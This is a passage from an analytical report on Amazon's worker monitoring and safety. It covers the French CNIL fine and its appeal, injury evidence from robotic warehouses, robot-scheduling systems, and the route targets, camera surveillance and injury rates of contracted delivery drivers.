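A regulator that finds no lawful basis for an indicator can stop the company from using it, whereas a breach of data minimisation may only require the company to keep less data or keep it for less time. The choice of ground therefore determined how much Amazon would have to change.

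### The CNIL's reasoning in 2023

The CNIL accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in managing its stock and orders, but objected to the monitoring it used to do so. In assessing the "stow machine gun" indicator, it reasoned that employees can expect some supervision but cannot reasonably expect their employer to follow their actions to the nearest second. It concluded that the intrusion on privacy and working conditions outweighed Amazon's interest in preventing errors.

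The CNIL's main concern about tracking idle time and latency was the pressure on workers to explain themselves. They had to "potentially justify each break or interruption", as quoted in *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a summary on the French government website Vie publique. The CNIL considered that nobody should have to account for short interruptions, and that checking each worker's total idle time once a week would meet Amazon's needs.

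The CNIL relied on a provision of the French labour code that lets an employer restrict workers' rights only where the restriction is justified by the task and proportionate. It also relied on guidance from European data protection authorities, under which a company weighing its interests against people's rights must consider the fear and anxiety that losing control over their data can cause. On this reading, the stress of monitoring counts in the legal assessment even if no worker is warned or dismissed.

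Amazon said it used the stored data to advise and reassign workers, plan teams, evaluate performance and decide on training. The CNIL replied that weekly figures for each worker would be enough for these purposes. If someone keeps making the same mistake for lack of training, for example, the weekly results will show it.

If a worker scans 300 items an hour for seven hours a day, Amazon would hold about 46,000 timed scans for that worker over a 31-day period with 22 working days. Weekly totals of items and of hours on the task would come to about ten numbers for the same period.

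Insurance Journal (2024) quotes the CNIL as calling it excessive to keep all the data and statistics "for all employees and temporary workers" for this long. The CNIL also found that Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers of its privacy policy, given adequate notice of video surveillance or properly secured access to the video software. Amazon did not contest these findings.

During the proceedings, Amazon offered to drop the "stow machine gun" indicator, raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30 and reduce data storage to seven days. The CNIL still fined the company, because it was judging the practices its inspectors had found.

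### The Conseil d'État's ruling in 2025

Amazon appealed in March 2024, and the Conseil d'État ruled on 23 December 2025. The official summary in ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the court found the indicators lawful under Article 6. It held that they did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions.

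According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court stressed how little each indicator covered. The stow machine gun applied to only one of the four direct tasks and signalled an abnormally short interval so that Amazon could correct a possible error. It did not require anyone to work at a particular speed. Idle time excluded pauses of less than ten minutes and did not govern workers' statutory breaks. Latency covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

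| | CNIL, December 2023 | Conseil d'État, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stow machine gun | Unlawful: workers cannot expect tracking to the nearest second | Lawful: it signals possible errors in one task and imposes no pace |
| Idle time | Unlawful: workers must justify pauses, and weekly totals would suffice | Lawful: it appears only after ten minutes and leaves legal breaks alone |
| Latency under ten minutes | Unlawful: workers must explain even short interruptions | Lawful: it covers only the moments around breaks |
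| Storage of the indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive: Amazon did not show that it needed each one for so long |

The court agreed with the CNIL on storage. Amazon had kept the indicators for 31 days whatever their purpose, and had not shown why it needed each one for that long. The court called this serious negligence and held that Amazon could not have been unaware that it was breaking the law.

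Amazon also argued that the CNIL had not properly explained the size of the fine. The court held that French law does not require the regulator to show its calculation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining €15 million relates to storage and how much to the uncontested breaches. The final fine is about €550 for each of the 27,200 people, 21,000 of them temporary, who worked in Amazon's French warehouses in 2019. By comparison, California's penalty for missing quota notices came to about $2,000 per affected worker.

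According to the CNIL, the Conseil d'État upheld the regulator's position in 97.5% of the 80 decisions it issued in CNIL cases in 2025. Most of the appeals filed that year came from people who wanted the CNIL to reopen a complaint it had closed, and only 11 concerned penalties, so this rate is a poor guide to how the court rules on fines.

### Real-time alerts and weekly totals

The disagreement over idle time is mainly about whether Amazon needs to know about a stoppage immediately. If a scanner breaks, an alert after ten minutes lets a supervisor bring a replacement. The CNIL's alternative, a weekly total, would reveal the lost time days later, too late to help. The court has the better argument here, because a weekly total is enough for evaluating people but not for repairing equipment.

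The same argument does not justify using the alert to evaluate the worker. A supervisor could respond to the stoppage, record its cause and delete the worker's name from the record. If Amazon also wants to know who takes excessive breaks, a weekly total would be enough. Amazon would still get a fast warning of stoppages without keeping each pause in a worker's file.

Amazon's promises weaken its claim that it needed the indicators in the form the inspectors found. An alert that triggers after 30 minutes is much worse at detecting a broken scanner than one that triggers after ten, and the company was ready to give up the "stow machine gun" indicator. This is only modest evidence, because a company facing a fine may offer to give up useful tools, but it suggests that Amazon could run its warehouses with less monitoring.

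The court's emphasis on narrow triggers is also open to question. Software can detect ten minutes without a scan only if it records the time of every scan, so the monitoring is continuous even though alerts are occasional. Amazon would reply, correctly, that it needs the scans anyway to know where its goods are. The indicators add little new data, but they use records of goods to monitor individual workers.

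The court also differed from the CNIL in assessing each indicator separately, by PPC Land's account. In its general view of the system, the CNIL considered the combined effect of precise tracking, letters and sanctions, and noted that Amazon could send someone for retraining after a single day of poor performance. It described the result as a change of scale from traditional supervision. Workers experience all of these measures together, so the CNIL's approach is better suited to judging pressure, though the court's gives operators clearer guidance on which tools they may use.

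### What the ruling protects

French warehouse workers gained some protection against long storage of their scanner data. The Conseil d'État did not set a maximum period, so an operator might still justify 31 days for a particular indicator and purpose. The burden is on the operator, though, and Amazon did not meet it. In Washington State, the regulator had to prove that the pace of work was hazardous, and it lost its case.

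Shorter storage would help a worker whose manager brings up an old pause, as happened in two of the American cases in the Senate report. If Amazon deletes detailed records after seven days, as it promised the CNIL, a manager cannot look up a particular half hour from two weeks ago.

Deletion can also hurt workers, because the records may support their side of a dispute. California's quota law lets certain workers ask for 90 days of their own speed data, nearly three times the period that the French court found excessive. The two rules address different risks, since an employer can use detailed records to build a case against a worker, and a worker without records cannot check the employer's figures. A company could address both risks by keeping weekly totals for longer and giving workers a copy of the detailed data before deleting it.

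The ruling does little to limit how closely Amazon measures work. Amazon may record every scan, display a worker's hourly output and alert a supervisor to a ten-minute pause. Storing detailed data for less time would not prevent letters under the 10% rule, which uses only two weekly averages. Because the court found the stow machine gun and idle-time indicators lawful, its judgment does not oblige Amazon to keep its promises to drop the first and relax the second.

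The court accepted the idle-time indicator partly because it excluded pauses of up to ten minutes, and the latency indicator because it applied only around breaks. An operator that flagged every two-minute pause throughout the day would have a weaker case. Amazon's American warehouses counted gaps of more than five minutes in 2020, and the judgment does not establish that such a rule would be lawful in France.

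Data protection law has limited power over the pace of work. Under the CNIL's proposal, Amazon could still have collected each worker's weekly output and used it in evaluations. It could have set the same demanding targets with far less data.

The CNIL remains stricter about cameras. In 2025, it penalised 16 organisations for breaking the rules on video surveillance of employees. It considers continuous filming of staff, such as at a shop's tills, unlawful without exceptional circumstances. Scanners capture much less of a person's behaviour than cameras do, which helps to explain the different treatment, although they can record more exactly how fast someone works.

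### Other European rulings

The administrative court in Hanover, Germany, had already sided with Amazon in February 2023, when it set aside an order by Lower Saxony's data protection authority that barred the company from continuously collecting performance data at its Winsen warehouse.

Penalties over automated decisions, a separate issue from monitoring, have been far larger. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reports a penalty of nearly €825 million against the ride-hailing company Uber, and Italian authorities have fined courier platforms.

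Amazon had asked the Conseil d'État to refer questions about the GDPR to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the French court refused because it thought the law was clear enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) included the French judgment in a digest of national rulings but has not itself decided whether indicators like Amazon's are lawful. Data protection authorities in other member states are therefore free to take the CNIL's view, though an operator that appeals can now cite the French and German judgments.

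## Robotic warehouses and worker injuries

Robotic warehouses bring goods to workers, so the machinery, as well as targets and monitoring, affects the pace of work. Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of shelf-carrying robots, in 2012. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had more than a million robots and over 1.5 million full- and part-time employees. Amazon says the robots take over the heaviest and most awkward tasks. Its critics say they make the remaining tasks faster and more repetitive.

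### From walking to standing

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles to find each item. In a robotic one, a low, flat robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker at a station. Amazon calls the unit a pod. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes it as a four-sided fabric bookcase divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep items in. The highest bins are about 2.4 metres up, so workers climb a ladder to reach them, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

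After the planning software chooses a pod and a station, a robot has to make the trip. *DeepFleet* describes how hundreds of robots on one floor can cause jams, deadlocks and waves of traffic that delay these trips. On sorting floors, similar robots carry one parcel at a time to the correct chute.

At the station, the worker finds the item, takes it out, scans it and turns to put it in a container. Stowing reverses these steps. BTW Media, a technology news site, describes a change from walking to stationary work, "with software controlling the queue."

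### How the queue affects the pace

In 2020, Reveal, the news outlet of the Center for Investigative Reporting, published an investigation of injuries at Amazon. It reported that Amazon expected workers to grab and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2020).

A picker handles one item every 36 seconds at the traditional rate of 100 an hour, and one every nine seconds at the robotic warehouse's rate of 400. If grabbing and scanning takes nine seconds in either building, the traditional picker spends the other 27 seconds walking and searching. Over nine working hours, the number of reaches rises from 900 to 3,600. Amazon's own study found that pickers in its robotic warehouses averaged about 2,400 items a shift, so the typical increase was smaller.

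Walking all day is tiring and exposes workers to trips and collisions, but it also rests their arms and shoulders between reaches. Robots that eliminate the walking also eliminate that rest.

Faster robots can also remove the pauses that remain. Suppose a picker spends 30 seconds on each shelf and the robots deliver one every 36 seconds, so the picker waits for ten minutes in every hour. If better traffic software cuts each trip by 10% and the station keeps the same number of robots, a shelf arrives about every 32 seconds and the waiting falls to just over four minutes. The picker handles 111 shelves an hour instead of 100, although nobody has raised a target. If shelves were already queuing at the station, shorter trips would not change the picker's pace, and Amazon could use fewer robots.

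Workers can't go faster than the queue delivers shelves, and they risk a warning if they go too slowly. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work," as Wilkins reports, which is slightly too strong because a worker can still take longer at each shelf. But where Amazon calculates expected rates from colleagues' recent speeds, faster shelf delivery also raises the rate workers are expected to meet. Amazon declined to test a 10- to 15-second gap between shelves, which would have used the same queue to slow people down.

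### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

Gordon Burtch, Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. They used 2016–2020 data from more than 140 American sites (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023. *ILR Review* published it in April 2025 (凤凰网, *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

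George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries were those that made the worker miss work, such as a broken bone or an injury from a fall. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often led to light duty. The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays.

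These percentages do not show whether total injuries rose, because that depends on how common each kind was to begin with. Take an invented traditional warehouse with three injuries of each kind per 100 workers:

| Injuries per 100 workers a year (invented) | Traditional | Robotic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Non-severe | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| All | 6.0 | 7.1 |

The total number of injuries rises by almost a fifth. It would fall only if the traditional warehouse had nearly two severe injuries for each non-severe one. The total doesn't show whether workers are better off, because it counts a broken leg and a sore wrist equally. A strain that never heals can also do more damage than a fracture that heals.

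The result changes again if we count injuries per item. Greenwood and his colleagues analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, some of whom described pick rates two to three times higher in robotic buildings. If output per worker doubled or tripled while minor injuries per worker rose by 77%, minor injuries per item fell by between 11% and 41%. Amazon could then correctly say that robots make each delivery safer, even though each worker is more likely to be hurt. This comparison is rough because the pick rates cover only some jobs, while the injury figures cover everyone in the building.

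In the same posts, workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work in the older buildings, but they also described burnout and "zoning out" from repetition. Many people may prefer the robotic job even if it causes more strains, so injury figures alone are not enough to judge which building is the better place to work.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random. Its robotic buildings largely handle small items, whereas many traditional ones handle bulky goods that are more likely to crush a foot or injure a back in one lift. This difference could explain part of the 40% fall in severe injuries. The seasonal pattern is harder to explain by differences in goods, because a building handles much the same goods from month to month. New temporary staff could still explain some of it if robotic sites hire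 more of them for the busy season.

### The Reveal investigation and the union figures

In an earlier comparison, Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), which points out that this is only a correlation. Reveal also found that Amazon's injury rates had risen in each of the previous four years.

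The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, reached a similar result from injury data that Amazon files with the government. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, quotes the coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic warehouses in 2019, more than 54% higher than at other Amazon warehouses.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the coalition's figure and the 40% fall in severe injuries. The coalition's "serious" injuries include those that put someone on light duty, most of which Burtch and his colleagues count as non-severe. But a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would raise the combined rate by 54% only if traditional warehouses had about four light-duty injuries for every one that kept someone off work. Across Amazon's American network in 2020, the rates were 3.3 for light-duty injuries and 2.6 for those that kept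 someone off work. The coalition's figure therefore probably also reflects other differences between the buildings, such as their size, age or staffing.

Comparing one site before and after it adds robots avoids some of these problems. OnLabor, citing Reveal, reports that the serious injury rate at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. The goods and the local workforce probably changed less in that time than they would differ between two warehouses. But reporters tend to pick striking examples, and injuries may have risen for other reasons.

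凤凰网 also describes an online survey by the coalition in February 2021, in which nearly 1,000 Amazon workers said robots sped up the work. People who answer a union survey are not a random sample, so it is weak evidence of how common this experience is.

### Amazon's reply

According to Tech Brew, Amazon disputed Reveal's classification of injuries as serious and said that the generous recovery time it grants inflated the numbers. The recovery-time argument is plausible for injuries that kept people off work, because a company that readily sends people home will record more of them. But it would explain the gap between robotic and traditional sites only if Amazon had been more generous at the robotic ones.

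Amazon also called the coalition's rates incomplete. Its spokesperson Maureen Lynch Vogel told Retail Brew (2023) that they left out large companies with similar operations that report under different industry codes. The coalition replied that it had used the codes Amazon chooses for itself. The dispute affects comparisons between Amazon and other companies, but not comparisons between two groups of Amazon's own warehouses.

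Amazon's best evidence covers 2022. In an article on robotics and safety, the company reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries causing time off that year than its other sites. The independent comparisons above stop at 2020, so both sets of figures could be right if Amazon improved safety at its robotic buildings in between. The result may also depend on which buildings Amazon counts as non-robotic, since furniture and book warehouses carry different risks. A researcher with a dated list of robotic warehouses could repeat the 2016–2020 comparison with newer OSHA records.

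In October 2026, Amazon called its critics' findings flawed and out of date. It said its global recordable injury rate had fallen by 43% since 2019, and its rate of injuries causing time off by 70%, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The number of robots grew over the same period, which fits Amazon's account. But company-wide rates cannot separate the effect of robots from that of job rotation, better workstations or more use of light duty.

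### What the newer systems optimise

Researchers trained DeepFleet, Amazon's model for coordinating its robots, on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. They then tested how well it could predict the next 60 seconds of robot traffic on seven warehouse floors over seven days. The most accurate version was off by about nine metres on average for robots' positions and by 3.4% for the time they lose to congestion. The paper lists the purposes of coordination as avoiding congestion and deadlocks, maximising throughput and completing orders on time.

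Amazon's DeepFleet model tracks each robot's position, heading, goal and load. It also uses the floor layout, including workstation locations, but these inputs do not describe the workers there. Amazon says DeepFleet will cut robot travel time by 10%, leading to faster delivery, lower costs and lower energy use. Its claim that robots reduce physical strain is based on the lifting they do, not on how DeepFleet schedules them.

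Worker safety is a clearer consideration in the stowing robot that Hudson and colleagues describe. The robot has placed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, and its designers want it to handle 80% of items at 300 an hour. It works on overhead shelves first, which spares people from reaching for the highest ones. Apart from that, its planner matches items to bins to maximise the number stowed per hour, allowing for the risk that an attempt will fail.

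A worker still has to take items out of containers, check them for damage and put them on a conveyor that feeds three robots. If all three robots ran at their target of 300 items an hour, this worker would have to handle 900 an hour, or one every four seconds. That is more than twice the fastest rate that human stowers reported to the Senate staff. Each robot has a buffer of 32 slots, so if the worker stopped, three full buffers would last about six minutes, which is enough for a short pause but not a meal break. The robots may run below their target, and placing items on a conveyor is easier than stowing them overhead. Still, a system that removes the need for a ladder can also create a job with a faster pace.

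In 2025, Amazon started using Vulcan, a newer robot with a sense of touch, in Spokane and Hamburg to take items from the highest and lowest shelves. Between January and March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%, according to 虎嗅网. It also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not plan how to pick the item. If it attempted all the other requests, it picked about 73 of every 100 items requested. The others required extra shelf trips and a human picker.

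Amazon's Blue Jay robotic system combined three robotic stations into one and could handle about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores. Amazon said that the system would keep employees' reaches within a comfortable zone (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). By February 2026, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay.

| System | Main aim | How it affects strain |
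|---|---|---|
| DeepFleet | Less congestion and faster robot trips | Only indirectly, through the flow of shelves |
| Stowing robot | 300 items an hour on densely packed shelves | Takes overhead shelves first |
| Vulcan | Picking and stowing at awkward heights | Less climbing and crouching |
| Blue Jay (withdrawn) | Three stations' work in less space | Less reaching and lifting |

None of these designs appears to limit how much one person handles. Amazon's engineers reduce strain by assigning some reaches to robots, but the number left for each worker depends on targets and staffing.

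### Scheduling with fatigue limits

Operations researchers have developed ways to put worker load into a schedule, mostly for factories and job rotation. The simplest gives each task a strain score and caps the total for each worker's shift. For a picker, the program could be

maximise Σⱼ xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ sⱼ·xⱼ ≤ S and Σⱼ xⱼ ≤ N

Here xⱼ is the number of items the worker takes from shelf height j, sⱼ is the strain of one such pick, S is the strain allowed per shift and N is the maximum number of picks.

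Suppose that a pick at waist height scores 1, a pick from a high or low shelf scores 3, and the strain cap S is 3,000. If a fifth of picks come from awkward heights, the average score is 1.4, and the worker can make about 2,140 picks. If a robot takes over all the awkward picks and only the strain cap applies, the program raises the worker's load to 3,000 picks. Each pick is then less straining on average, but the total strain stays at 3,000. If the number of picks is also limited to N = 1,940, the upper limit that Amazon's Elderwand team estimated for the lower back, the worker makes 1,940 picks before and after the robot arrives, and the total strain falls by 29%. The robot therefore protects workers best when a separate limit applies to repetition.

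A shift total ignores the timing of breaks. Researchers often model fatigue as a number F that rises from 0 towards 1 during work and falls during rest:

work: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)·e^(−λt)

rest: F(t) = F₀·e^(−μt)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the period, and λ and μ are the rates at which the worker tires and recovers. With invented values of λ = 0.5 and μ = 2 per hour, four hours of unbroken work bring fatigue to 0.86. If the worker instead rests for the last five minutes of every hour, fatigue peaks at 0.73, with 20 minutes less work done. A scheduler can time pauses in the flow of shelves to keep F below a chosen level.

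Choosing the numbers is the hard part because people tire and recover at different speeds, and the same person's speeds may change after a bad night. A scheduler that adapted to each worker would need detailed personal data, such as the timed scans in the French case or even heart rates, and an operator could use that data to find the people who tire fastest. A single cap for all workers needs much less data, but it will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

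### What more automation would change

Most of Amazon's million robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up an item or parcel, according to 虎嗅网. Amazon plans to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and to expand Vulcan in 2027, though such plans can slip. The Senate HELP Committee lists an earlier Amazon plan to automate its warehouses by 2025 among matters for further investigation.

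The Independent reports Amazon's claim that a person working with Vulcan can work three times as quickly, because the arm picks items while the person does the rest. A warehouse with 300 pickers and six injuries per 100 workers a year has 18 injuries annually. If 100 people with robots did the same work and the rate rose to nine per 100, injuries would halve to nine, but each remaining worker would face a 50% higher risk. Whether safety appeared to have improved would depend on whether the operator reported the total or the rate.

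Amazon might not cut staff in this proportion, because it can use the extra capacity to deliver more. Soon after unveiling Vulcan, it announced same-day delivery for some orders placed after 6 p.m., according to The Independent. Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of a battle between robots and humans is a "myth". Amazon says that its newest warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering. Those jobs carry different risks from picking, and far fewer people do them than pick and stow.

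The remaining pickers would increasingly handle items the robots cannot, such as those that are hard to see, grip or separate from their neighbours. These items take longer to pick and arrive irregularly, so an hourly rate based on ordinary picking would be too high. An idle-time rule would also work badly, because pickers have nothing to scan while they wait for a robot to fail.

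## Route targets and in-van cameras for Amazon delivery drivers

The length of a delivery route sets a driver's pace, much as the flow of shelves sets a picker's, but most of Amazon's drivers work for contractors. Amazon calls these thousands of small firms delivery service partners. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) describes how the arrangement works, using thousands of pages of company records from a federal labour case.

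### Routes, contractors and scorecards

Amazon's software plans the routes. Contractors hire and pay the drivers, but Amazon has to approve each new driver and can "deactivate" drivers, ending their permission to deliver its parcels. Contractors must also share their drivers' live locations with Amazon.

Amazon says that contractors choose how many routes to run and who drives them, and can change the order of stops. It told contractors to have drivers "trust your delivery route" even when it looks circular, because the software avoids awkward manoeuvres such as left turns. Amazon calls this a recommendation, but some drivers told Eidelson that their managers made them follow the route exactly, to help the algorithm learn.

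Amazon rates each contractor, and the rating affects the contractor's pay. Johnathon Ervin, who ran a contractor called Battle-Tested Strategies in Palmdale, California, testified that his pay per parcel would drop if Amazon rated his firm "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus". In February 2023, Amazon told him it was cutting that pay because fewer than 95% of his staff had followed its uniform rules for several weeks.

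If a contractor runs 30 vans that each deliver 230 parcels a day, and the top rating is worth five cents a parcel, the rating brings in $345 a day, or about $126,000 a year. The Amazon advertisement that recruited Ervin offered owners earnings of up to $300,000 a year, so an owner could lose more than a third of that by dropping one grade.

The pressure reaches drivers through a leaderboard that Amazon gives each delivery firm's owner, which ranks the firm's drivers. In the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Worst Mile* (2022), a driver in Indianapolis said she knew at least 15 colleagues who had lost their jobs over low rankings. The centre's member unions include the Teamsters, who are organising Amazon's delivery drivers.

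### From a route to minutes per stop

New York drivers typically work ten-hour shifts and deliver up to 230 parcels a day, according to *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union* (Wuthmann, 2026). Drivers elsewhere told Eidelson that on some days they had an average of two minutes per stop.

Suppose a driver has 190 stops in a ten-hour shift, with an hour of breaks and 90 minutes for loading the van and driving to and from the area. That leaves 450 minutes, or about 2 minutes 22 seconds per stop, to drive from the last address, find the parcel, walk to the door and take a photograph. If ten stops each take five minutes longer than planned, the driver is 50 minutes behind. The driver can recover the time by cutting 17 seconds from each of the other 180 stops or by giving up most of the breaks, which is easier because it doesn't require working faster.

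The number of stops is also a poor proxy for the amount of work. One stop can mean deliveries to several neighbouring homes, or carrying a set of dumbbells up several flights of stairs. Amazon says its routes account for geography, traffic and the complexity of stops.

Some reported workloads are much higher. In one lawsuit, a Sacramento contractor claimed that Amazon expected 350 to 400 parcels per van per day at peak times. Another contractor complained on a private Amazon forum about "a stop every 36 seconds". That would be 100 stops an hour, which nobody could sustain for a whole shift, so the figure probably describes a short, dense stretch. Nearly 20 other contractors replied that more stops had led to more injury claims. They had a financial interest in shorter routes, but their account carries some weight because they saw the claims.

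Amazon denies that drivers have fixed quotas and says that "the vast majority of routes are finished on-time or early". But drivers can finish on time by skipping breaks, so this does not show that the routes leave enough time. If Amazon estimates stop times from completed routes, skipped breaks could also make later long routes look feasible.

Unfinished parcels can end up with colleagues. Ervin testified that Amazon asked him during shifts why his drivers were behind, told him they had "stopped too much" and sometimes redeployed his other drivers without going through him. He also says that on a 107°F (42°C) day in 2022, an Amazon representative threatened him with breach of contract after he said some parcels would have to wait. During a storm the next winter, he says, a manager insisted that his drivers attempt deliveries even though the police had closed roads.

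Amazon disputes much of this. It denies that Ervin pressed for heat protections or lighter workloads, and says it ended his contract over repeated safety violations, including the use of vans with faulty brakes. Ervin is suing Amazon, so he has reason to portray the company badly, though he gave some of his account under oath. A routing formula gives a missed delivery a fixed penalty, but a missed delivery can put a contractor's whole business at risk when Amazon is its only customer.

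### Driving scores, cameras and glasses

Amazon requires drivers to use an app called Mentor, which scores their driving on measures such as speeding and seat-belt use. In 2020, it began fitting delivery vans with camera units made by Netradyne, a transport technology company. Each unit has four cameras, according to Retail Systems' *Amazon installs AI-cameras to monitor delivery drivers*, and software analyses the video for signs of unsafe driving, including yawns and eye movements. Amazon planned to have the units in nearly all its branded American vans by April 2023.

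Amazon told New York City's council that when the system detects unsafe behaviour, the driver gets an alert during a delivery stop and the contractor gets a notice so it can coach the driver. Amazon says only a few trained people review the footage, and only after a specific safety event. It also says drivers can turn the cameras off during breaks and dispute any alert they think is wrong.

In October 2025, Amazon announced that it was developing smart glasses for drivers. *Amazon AI smart glasses delivery drivers speed up automation push* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the glasses will scan parcels, show walking directions and record proof of delivery, so drivers won't need a phone for these tasks. Saving ten seconds at each of 190 stops would free about half an hour a day, which the routing software could fill with about 13 more stops.

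### When safe driving costs time

Drivers told Eidelson that the cameras had flagged them for yawning, for drinking water and for having breasts that hid the seat belt. Amazon does not appear to publish an error rate. A driver with 190 stops may fasten the belt 190 times a day, so even if the software misjudged only one check in 200, the driver would get about one false alert a day. A driver whose body hides the belt would get many more.

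Correct alerts can conflict with the route schedule. Retail Systems reports that, according to one driver, a yawn could trigger a prompt to take a 15-minute break. On the invented route, six stops take 15 minutes. If the software prompts the break without shortening the route, the driver has to make up the time later, while tired.

Other conflicts arise at particular addresses. Michael Leib, who drove for Battle-Tested Strategies, says dogs bit him four times on the job. He testified that Amazon promised to take one of the houses off his route and never did. His colleague Deion Steppes testified that Amazon marked him down for slow delivery on a day when a customer had threatened him with a shotgun. Amazon says it doesn't expect drivers to deliver where they feel unsafe, and that its app lets them report dogs. But this policy protects drivers only if the lost time doesn't count against their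 scores, and Steppes's account suggests that it did.

Contractors can't always resolve these conflicts themselves. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, two firms in Portland, Oregon, claimed in a lawsuit that Amazon refused to let them use smaller vans on narrow hill streets or adjust routes for terrain and traffic.

Amazon's strongest evidence for the cameras is its crash record. In 2023 it reported that accident rates across its delivery network had fallen by 35% since it began installing the cameras. It also told the New York council that its serious crash rate in the city improved by 35.7% between 2024 and 2025, and credited the technology with part of the improvement.

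The cameras may well prevent crashes, since an alert can interrupt a dangerous habit. But the 35% figure compares two periods, and the first began during the pandemic, when traffic and delivery volumes were unusual. Comparing vans with and without cameras in the same months would have been more convincing, and Amazon could have done this during the rollout. The New York improvement came well after Amazon expected nearly all its vans to have cameras, so better alerts, coaching or other changes are more likely to explain it than the cameras' arrival.

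### Breaks and restrooms

Amazon says that its routes include several breaks, that drivers can use the restroom whenever they need to, and that its app shows them where to find one. Many drivers told Eidelson that they still urinate in bottles to save time, and one said her manager suggested a funnel. Some rearrange boxes beforehand to block the camera's view.

Some of these drivers are trying to organise a union, and interviews can't show how common the practice is, but Amazon's data could. Amazon tracks drivers' locations, and its systems mark in yellow, orange or red the places where a driver "has spent excessive amounts of time". The same records could show how many drivers take their scheduled breaks, on which routes they miss them, and whether a detour to a restroom turns the map red. In a suburb with no public restroom nearby, a 12-minute detour takes the invented driver as long as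 about five stops.

### Injuries among contractors' drivers

Amazon reports that the recordable injury rate in its US courier operations fell by 19% in 2025 and by 59% over six years, but those figures don't include its contractors' drivers. The evidence on those drivers' injuries comes from the contractors' own filings with OSHA.

| Group | Period | Recordable injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
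| Amazon contractors, United States | 2020 | 13.3 |
| Amazon contractors, United States | 2021 | 18.3 |
| Other courier companies, United States | 2021 | 7.6 |
| Amazon contractors, New York City study | 2023–2024 | 9.2 |

The Strategic Organizing Center calculated the first three rates. For 2021, it found filings from only 201 contractors, about a tenth of the total, and the missing firms could have higher or lower rates. The comparison with other couriers also somewhat overstates the gap, because their workforce includes office staff and sorters, while contractors employ mainly drivers. Still, 18.3 is so high that these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

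The last rate comes from the NYC Comptroller's *Growth of E-Commerce Exacerbated Traffic Crashes, Pollution, and Workplace Injuries*. The comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, compared a rate of 8.3 for all the last-mile depots it studied with 2.4 for private employers nationwide. The national rate is a poor benchmark for couriers because their work is dangerous everywhere. The 9.2 rate is close to the courier average of 9.7 that Amazon cites for 2023. The fall from 18.3 to 9.2 doesn't show that the work became safer, because the two studies cover different firms.

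Pinnacol Assurance, Colorado's largest workers' compensation insurer, ranked the most common injuries among drivers for Amazon's contractors in 2020. Slips, trips and falls came first, followed by strains, dog bites and vehicle accidents. Cameras that watch for unsafe driving target only the last of these. A Pinnacol safety expert said rushing is a particular hazard for these drivers because they make so many stops in a shift.

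The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Backs Delivery Protection Act to Rein in Amazon* (2026) reports that injury-causing crashes rose in 78% of the areas around new last-mile depots after they opened. That figure covers all traffic and several companies, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's drivers. Amazon said the comptroller's report used "incomplete data", according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Heavy traffic and crashes abound around Queens' 19 last mile warehouses* (2025).

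### The 2023 citation in Sumner

In June 2023, Washington State's workplace regulator, L&I, cited Amazon over how fast drivers had to load their vans at a Sumner facility. The agency found a high or very high risk of lower back injury, according to The Columbian. Drivers did not have enough time to lift properly or accept help from Amazon's staff, so it was "impractical" to follow the company's safety training.

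L&I measured the risk with the Composite Lifting Index, a federal formula that compares what a worker lifts with a recommended limit. A score of 1 or less means low risk, and the Sumner drivers scored 2.24 and 3.1. The recommended limit falls as people lift more often, so giving drivers more time to load can lower the score even if the bags weigh the same. L&I recommended more loading time, smaller and lighter bags, and more staff to coach drivers on lifting.

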